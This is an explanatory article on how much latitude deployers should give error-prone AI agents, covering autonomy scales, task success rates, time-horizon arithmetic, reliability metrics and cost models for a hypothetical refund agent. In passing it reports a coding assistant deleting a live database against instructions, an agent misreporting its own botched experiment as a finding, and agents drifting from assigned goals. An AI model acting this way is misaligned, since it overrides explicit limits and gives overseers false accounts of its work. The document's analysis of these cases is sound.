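# How much latitude organisations should give AI agents that are expected to make mistakes

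## What does it mean to give an AI agent latitude?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Companies now run agents that write software, file expenses and repair gaps in industrial data. Latitude is the range of actions an agent may take without asking a person first. The organisation that deploys an agent, its deployer, has to decide how much latitude to give it. This decision matters because agents make mistakes, and when an agent acts without asking, its mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them.

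### What an agent is

Researchers have no agreed definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it continues among the leading AI companies. OpenAI stresses independence, defining agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. For an empirical study of agents, Anthropic used a simpler definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition suits deployers best because they can list an agent's tools and count its actions.

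An agent has a model, tools, memory and a loop. The model, usually a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text), chooses the next step. Tools are functions it can call, such as a search, a database query or a bank transfer. Memory records earlier steps or jobs. The loop is the software that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. Engineers call the software around the model the harness.

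Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks an expense category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent works out that it does not know the cap and may ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before trying again. A chatbot with the same model could explain how to file the claim, but the traveller would have to file it.

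Agents also differ from ordinary automation. In the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a workflow with every step scripted in advance counts as automation, and an agent is worth having where people can state the goal and the constraints but cannot list the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, likewise names "underspecified objectives" as something agents handle and earlier language-model systems did not. Many ordinary errors arise because the agent fills in what the instructions leave open and can do so wrongly.

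The harness affects results as much as the model does. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5's score on a set of coding problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1% once engineers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work. On WildClawBench, a newer test, results change when the same tasks are run with a different harness. A deployer therefore cannot infer an agent's error rate from its model's published score.

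### Error, hallucination and drift

An error is an action or answer that is wrong by the standard of the task. For example, an expense agent makes an error if it files a dinner under "travel".

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, with invented references in a research summary being a familiar example. With agents, the term also covers false reports of their own actions, such as reporting that a confirmation email was sent when it wasn't. These false reports are more of a problem for deployers, because an agent's own report is often the first thing anyone reads about its work.

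Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over a long task, or over months as models, data and tools change. Liu describes two forms. In goal-pursuit drift, the agent carries on after the person in charge has changed their mind. For example, an agent chasing overdue invoices keeps sending reminders to a customer who has since agreed a payment plan. In procedural drift, someone or something alters the stored files that guide the agent, and the change affects every later job. A test on launch day gives a fair idea of how often the agent misfiles a dinner expense, but it does not predict drift.

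Small errors also compound, because each step of the loop starts from the result of the last. Engineers at ExxonMobil limited the reasoning chains in one of their systems to three or four steps for this reason. That limit is cautious compared with multi-agent systems that, according to Anthropic, now work for hours.

### The parts of latitude

In an invented example, a refund agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month for an online shop. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs the shop $40.

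An agent's deployer can set several limits separately. The first is which systems the agent can reach. The refund agent needs the order records and the payment system, but not staff files. The second is what the agent may do in each system. The World Economic Forum divides this authority into reading, writing, executing, communicating and transacting, and the refund agent might be allowed to read orders and pay customers but not to edit an address. Spending needs a limit per refund and per day. Running time needs a limit too, because a loop can otherwise run indefinitely. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the cost of each step, the total time and the depth to which an agent may start further agents.

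Latitude also includes what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic's products let a user mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so an agent might be free to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation. A checkpoint is a point where the deployer requires a person's approval before the agent continues. Safin and Balta write in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) that a checkpoint stops the work at a set step, however good the output is and however confident the agent is. The person may then approve, reject or correct the work. Stopping because the agent is unsure is different, because it depends on the agent's own judgement.

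A deployer can impose any of these limits with an instruction, such as telling the refund agent to pay no more than $100. It can also use a permission, which is access that the surrounding software grants or refuses regardless of the agent's instructions. An instruction works only as long as the model follows it. If the payment system rejects transfers above $100, the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake. A deployer that relies on instructions alone may believe it has granted much less latitude than the agent has.

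Zhou and colleagues describe layered permissions, in which individual projects cannot override organisation-wide rules. The same agent can then run under different limits in two departments without any change to its model.

### Capability and permission

What an AI agent can do is a poor guide to how much latitude it should have. Two systems at ExxonMobil illustrate this. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates each one for technical capability, from C1 to C5, and separately for the autonomy the company allows it, from A1 to A5.

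One AI system repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it finds the gap, reads the logs to identify the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing records. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, which means it can complete an open-ended task alone. But the company runs it at A3, where a person monitors the outcomes and approves the consequential jobs, because a bad repair can corrupt every system that uses the data.

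The other system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It queries databases, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is rated C3, which would support supervised action, but the company holds it at A2, where it may only advise. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or take back a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well.

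So each system has less freedom than its abilities would support, and how much it gets depends on whether someone can check its output and undo its actions. Zheng and colleagues call the data system's repairs reversible, but they also warn that an unsupervised repair can degrade data silently, and people can't reverse a fault they haven't noticed. They leave evaluation of the framework across applications to future work, so the two cases show how a company assigned its levels, but not that the assignments prevented any harm.

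Zheng and colleagues compare the arrangement to employment, where someone able to do a job may still need approval before doing it. The World Economic Forum uses the same comparison but notes that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose. The deployer therefore has to build in some of the restraint that an employee's own caution would provide.

### Two scales of autonomy

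Numbered scales of autonomy are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back through the levels that engineers and regulators use for driverless cars to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the role left to the user. The paper follows a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five roles, keeping the model, the tools and the computer the same.

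As an operator, the user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over any of them, for instance if the agent invents references. As a consultant, the user can no longer take over tasks. The agent plans and carries out the work, asks for the user's expertise and preferences, and accepts comments. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential step. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

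The Allowed Autonomy Levels of Zheng and colleagues start from how much accountability the organisation is ready to accept.

| Level | The person's part | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the task, calling the agent as needed | Run one bounded task when called | One bad result, which the caller corrects |
| A2, "instructions on" | Instructs, then decides and acts | Recommend only | Bad advice that spoils a human decision |
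| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out a workflow, with approval, a way back or some other mitigation | An unwanted action, with harm limited by supervision |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints beforehand | Complete open-ended work, including irreversible steps | A flaw in the design or the specification |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Decide and act within that policy | A breakdown of governance |

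A reviewer first rates the agent's capability, which determines the highest level it can be given, and then asks whether the risk at the proposed level is acceptable. If even A1 carries too much risk, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. At level 2, where the user is a collaborator, the agent carries out tasks of its own, but an agent at A2 carries out none. Level 4, where the user is an approver, is closest to A3, because at A4 nobody approves individual actions. A reference to "Level 4" in a contract or policy is therefore ambiguous unless the document names the scale.

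Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They are right, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. But their proposed test blurs this distinction. An evaluator finds the least user involvement with which the agent reaches a set success rate, and assigns the autonomy level accordingly. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much freedom a deployer should give it, which depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

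### What one number leaves out

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only call a calculator and runs all day without supervision. It scores high for autonomy but can do very little damage. Safin and Balta build on this observation by adding a second axis, agency, which is roughly the agent's reach. The lowest level is a model that works only with the text it receives. The levels above it are, in order, an agent with safe local tools, one that can read outside sources, one that can make changes that are easy to reverse, and one that can make committed changes such as payments or final legal filings.

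Two of Safin and Balta's examples are opposites in both human involvement and the agent's power to act. One agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without human direction, but cannot alter official records. The other can update official records and send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. The first would rank far higher on a scale of autonomy, although the second could do much more harm in a single action. Safin and Balta argue that involvement and power constrain each other, since a person who is less involved has fewer chances to correct mistakes. They sketch curves of workable combinations, but say the curves are not based on a formal relationship.

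They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it, whereas the Allowed Autonomy Levels include it in the grade. Two agents could both be rated A3, one because a person approves each step and the other because every step can be undone, though nobody approves it. Those two agents will fail in different ways and need different staff.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) goes further and profiles each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Even a profile describes the agent as a whole, so it won't show a deployer which actions need approval. The refund agent, for example, might look up orders and pay $30 without asking but need a signature to pay $300.

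### Planning for the wrong answer

A deployer that gives an agent any latitude should expect errors and plan for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Liu describes a persistent gap between how well models perform alone and how often agents finish realistic tasks.

Asking what happens when an AI agent is wrong produces a separate answer for each action: who would notice, how soon, how hard the mistake would be to undo, and how many cases it would affect in the meantime. The usual question before a launch, whether the agent is good enough, produces one answer for the whole agent, generally a test score. If a shop's refund agent wrongly turns down a customer, the customer will probably complain, and the shop can pay late. If the agent pays a customer twice, the customer has little reason to report it. The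 shop therefore needs to block duplicate payments and regularly check approved refunds, neither of which requires a better model.

Accuracy still matters, because an agent that is wrong half the time is hardly worth supervising, even if the shop can easily reverse its decisions. Too much caution is also a problem because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that made it useful. But a better model reduces only the number of errors. If the refund agent's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, a duplicate payment would be just as hard to spot, and the people checking for one would have had less practice at finding it.

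## How often do AI agents make mistakes, and in what pattern?

An AI agent's error rate varies so much by task that a single overall figure is of little use to a deployer. OpenAI's researchers hand part of their work to coding agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well the agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October 2026, the agents needed no human help on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on an estimated 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

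### Success rates on real work

Agents are less likely to finish longer jobs without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of jobs that OpenAI's agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what work they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. A job also counts as aided whenever a person steps in, whether the agent had broken something or only needed a hint.

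Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models against the standard it uses for its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The group then tested newer models, and in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard.

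The same output can therefore be scored as two-thirds right or as a complete failure, depending on who marks it and how. An organisation can use the partial score if someone will finish the work, but it needs the pass-or-fail result if it plans to send the work straight to a customer.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, even though it had many examples to follow. But it usually got one basic chart-making task right first time, so Epoch had to drop that task from the test and now partly automates it.

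METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, saw a similar split when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

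Clerical work on a computer is easier to specify, but agents still fail at a fair amount of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers call agents' uneven performance across tasks "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. An agent's success on a difficult task is therefore weak evidence that it can do an easy one unsupervised.

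### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents by the length of the tasks they can handle, defined as the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon does not measure how long they run.

To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

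The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with precise instructions and results that software can mark. The people who set the times did not already know the project, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire and may be much less for someone who knows the system. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when the whole result is marked, not only what an automatic test can check. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so a hospital or an insurer can learn very little about its own paperwork from a horizon measured on software tasks.

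In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough that such a model fails them. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

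*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. That month, METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. The results of many jobs in an ordinary company can't be verified in the same way.

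### From 50% to 99%

Few deployers would accept an agent that fails half the time. Even the refund agent gets only 2% of its decisions wrong. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success, but none higher. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Faulty test tasks are common. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, were broken. No test can confirm an error rate smaller than its own. If the answer key is wrong for one task in a hundred, an agent that never made a mistake would score only 99%.

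In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the missing figures. His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent faces the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. The agent's chance of success over two hours is therefore its chance over one hour multiplied by itself, and its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, the same pattern as radioactive decay.

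If S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the hazard, then S(t) = e^(−ht). At the 50% horizon, T50, the chance is one half, so h = ln 2 / T50. Substituting this gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The horizon is therefore a half-life. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate S: t = T50 × log₂(1/S). The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considers measurable.

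| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | about 5 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | about 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | about 1 minute 23 seconds |

By this arithmetic, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two working days would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Cutting the tolerated error rate tenfold means cutting the task length roughly tenfold. To do one-hour tasks with 99% reliability, an agent would need to succeed half the time on tasks of about 69 hours.

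### Where the half-life model fails

METR's 80% horizons can be used to test the half-life model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For the earlier model o3, which had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, it predicts 30 minutes, but METR measured 20. Both agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

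The gap widens as the required reliability rises. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while a logistic curve drawn through METR's two measured points gives about 30 seconds. Both are extrapolations far outside the range that METR tested. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon had a curve of the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be just under three hours instead of the five that the half-life model gives, and its 99% horizon would be three or four minutes instead of 14.

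On long tasks, by contrast, the constant-hazard model underestimates success. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs in October, so they should have finished about 21% of jobs twice as long. They finished 35%. In March, the predicted rate would have been 5%, and the estimated rate was 13%. OpenAI's researchers chose which jobs to hand over, which may explain part of the difference.

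A more basic reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, six runs would give mixed results on more than nine tasks in ten.

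This also accounts for the errors at both ends. Short tasks that the agent can't do however often it tries lower its success rate on short work, and long tasks that suit it well raise its success rate on long work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A deployer that cuts a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may gain much less reliability than the half-life formula suggests.

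Ord's formula is still useful as a warning about how fast a 50% figure shrinks. But a deployer should not use it to decide how long a job an agent may do alone, because much of the risk depends on which tasks the agent gets. If the refund agent's 200 errors a month are scattered at random over 10,000 requests, the shop cannot predict where the next one will fall. But if most come from orders paid partly by gift card, the shop can learn that from a sample and send those orders to a person.

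### The same task, five times

A deployer can measure whether errors are scattered or concentrated by running each task more than once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. Their idea of reliability comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often.

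Rabanser and colleagues used two tests. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and then issues refunds or changes bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Each model did every task five times. Where they could, they turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random.

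They split reliability into four dimensions, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with 12 measures between them. The measure closest to METR's finding about GPT-5 is outcome consistency. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeeded. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. (An early draft of the paper stated the calculation wrongly, so figures from it may not match.)

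An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly consistent. If an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third, its success rate is 60%, but its consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3 = 0.79. Five of its six failures are on the same task, where a deployer can find them. If it had succeeded three times out of five on every task, its success rate would still be 60%, but its consistency would be 0.04.

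Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare runs. Costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

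Low consistency undermines the usual pilot, which runs each case once. An agent that handles 50 sample cases correctly may fail on some of them the following week, with nothing changed. A pilot would reveal this only if it ran each case several times, even if that meant using fewer cases.

Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change slightly. The researchers made tools fail one time in five, renamed fields and changed date formats, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most models still performed well with broken tools and altered formats. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models. For example, a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" can get a different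 result.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models from all three companies followed the same pattern, so switching supplier would not have helped much.

An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so sufficiently accurate models would close this gap without special effort, but the models in the study were far from that accurate. The study uses only two tests, with a single harness for each, and because there are just 26 airline tasks, each one is worth nearly four percentage points of a model's score. It also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and the Fable models. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability improved at different speeds up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how reliable any one agent is now.

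### Confidence

An unreliable agent is easier to manage if its confidence drops when it is about to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was in the result, then examined two properties of the answers.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many of the older models were badly calibrated. Recent ones are noticeably better, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Errors in the test caused part of the earlier problem, because agents looked overconfident when a faulty answer key marked their confident, correct answers wrong. Calibration improved once the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks.

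Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. The researchers paired every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher score. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Suppose the refund agent reported 98% confidence on every request and was right on 98% of them. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find the 200 wrong decisions. A deployer that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs discrimination, which means lower confidence on wrong decisions than on right ones. Discrimination has improved less dependably than calibration.

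### Wrong charges and refunds

Rabanser and colleagues also assessed how harmful the agents' mistakes would be. On τ-bench they checked whether the agents followed four rules, which covered unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks and customers' attempts to get round company policy. A language model read the full record of each conversation and graded any violation as low, medium or high severity.

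The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. This is only partly reassuring for a shop with a refund agent, because the error that matters most to it is also the most persistent. The grader was an AI model and will have made mistakes too, though refund arithmetic is easier to check than most things.

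The study's safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a medium-severity violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation on 2%. The difference matters to a deployer, because the first agent might refund a few dollars too much while the second might expose a customer's personal data. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A deployer would learn little about that risk from the assistant's success rate.

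### How one error leads to another

Within a single run, an early mistake can make later ones more likely, but the half-life model treats every minute of a task as equally risky.

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of making no mistakes falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it takes 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain how small gains in step accuracy can produce large gains in the length of tasks an agent can complete.

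They then tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn it got a few of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't count again. Step accuracy still fell as the run went on.

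To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record held, the more often the model got the next turn wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so a record full of mistakes leads it to make more. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not.

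Most leading agents now use reasoning models, which limits the problem, but it still matters for deployers that turn reasoning off to save money or time. After an agent running without reasoning makes a mistake, restarting it with a clean record will probably work better than telling it to correct itself and carry on.

### Drift during a task and after an update

An agent can also carry out every step competently but lose sight of its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal to follow while trading in a simulated stock market, then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Drift was worse in agents that tended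 to repeat patterns from their recent history, and this tendency increased as the history grew.

Newer models are harder to divert from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated market and found recent models largely robust to direct pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A company creates this situation when it starts a job on a cheap model and passes the difficult part to a better one. However, a simulated market differs greatly from an accounts department, and neither study gives a rate of drift that a deployer could apply to its own agents.

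Behaviour also changes when a supplier replaces the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. A programmer would quickly delete the marks, but a program that fed the code straight into another system would have stopped working.

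Those models are long obsolete, but the 2026 results suggest the same risk. On GAIA, confidence scores became worse at separating successes from failures in some of the newest models. An upgrade could therefore raise an agent's success rate while making its confidence scores a poorer guide to which cases need checking. A deployer that had set its checks around the old scores would then miss a larger share of the agent's errors than before.

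### Hallucination

Hallucination rates depend heavily on how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%). But it also answered far more incorrectly (75% against 26%), because it almost never declined to answer, while the newer model declined 52% of the questions.

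Neither percentage can serve as an estimate for a current agent, because both models are more than a year old and SimpleQA tests what a model remembers without looking anything up. An agent with a search tool or a customer database should invent fewer facts. The comparison does show that an accuracy figure is incomplete without the share of questions the model left unanswered, so a deployer should ask a supplier for both.

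By late 2026, made-up facts had become less prominent among the failures users noticed. After using Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and are harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is consistent with the failures of judgement that METR and Epoch recorded.

Agents still make false statements about their own work. In Hong and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so a reader who didn't check the settings would have had little reason to question the explanation.

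## How can an organisation decide which error rate is acceptable?

The error rate a deployer can accept depends on how much harm the errors do, who bears it and how well people do the same work. There are four main tests. Businesses and insurers calculate expected loss, which is the frequency of errors multiplied by the average cost of each. Managers compare the agent with the staff who do the work now, as Epoch did when it held models to its standard for employees. Aviation and industrial-safety engineers set a limit on severe harm that applies however large the savings are. Teams that run large websites set an error budget, which is a stated allowance of failures, and stop taking new risks once they have used it up. Each test misses something, so most deployers will need more than one.

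### Expected loss

If an agent handles N cases a month, its cost is

monthly cost = N × (c + p × L)

where c is the cost of handling a case, p is the error rate and L is the average loss per error.

Suppose the shop's staff cost $4 a case and get 1% of refund decisions wrong. For 10,000 requests a month, their work costs $40,000 and their 100 errors cost $4,000, for a total of $44,000. The refund agent costs $0.50 a case, or $5,000, and its 200 errors cost $8,000, for a total of $13,000. The agent saves the shop $31,000 a month, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

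The same formula gives the error rate at which the saving disappears. A case costs $4.40 when a person handles it, including 40 cents for the average loss from errors. With the agent, it costs $0.50 plus $40 × p, where p is the agent's error rate. The two costs are equal when p = 3.90 / 40, or 9.75%.

The break-even rate of 9.75% is a poor target because the agent would get 975 requests wrong every month, and each error would probably cost more than $40 once customers started to warn each other about the shop. The formula also omits the time people spend supervising. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software agents, proposes choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting computing costs, expected losses from failure and the human attention the plan uses. If supervising the refund agent cost $6,000 a month, the break-even rate would fall to 8.25%.

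A deployer also needs to know whether a lower error rate is worth paying for. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, describes a service with $1 million in revenue. Raising the share of requests it answers successfully from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less. For the shop, cutting the agent's error rate from 2% to 1% would save $4,000 a month, which is the most it should pay for a better model or extra checks.

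The losses from an agent's mistakes depend on the job as well as the model. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulate how an insurer might price these mistakes. When every customer of an AI product was charged the same premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. The amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the mismatch is general. An agent that wrongly overwrites a file does little harm in a test environment but a lot in a live accounting system.

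Figures for actual losses caused by agents are scarce. Xu and colleagues had to combine simulations with other evidence because insurers have no claims histories for agents yet. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that organisations are reluctant to report failures publicly because they fear for their reputations. A shop can count its own wrong refunds, but it will have little data for estimating the chance of a much worse error.

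### A rare and expensive fault

Suppose the refund agent can read the whole customer database and exposes it once in every 100,000 cases, at a cost of $2 million per leak. A leak would then happen every ten months on average, adding $200,000 to the expected monthly cost.

| Monthly cost | Staff | Agent | Agent with access to all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | $40,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
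| Ordinary errors | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Exposed records | none | none | $200,000 |
| Total | $44,000 | $13,000 | $213,000 |

The agent is now far more expensive than the staff, and making its refund decisions more accurate would hardly help, because it would still cost $205,000 a month even if it never made another ordinary error. To be cheaper than staff while keeping its access, it would have to leak the records less than once in about 645,000 cases, which is more than five years of work. The shop would struggle to tell whether the agent had met that standard, because even at the original rate there is a 55% chance that the first six months would pass without a leak.

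But the agent doesn't need the whole database to decide on a refund. If the shop's software lets it open only the order in question, the agent cannot expose everyone's records, and the expected cost returns to about $13,000.

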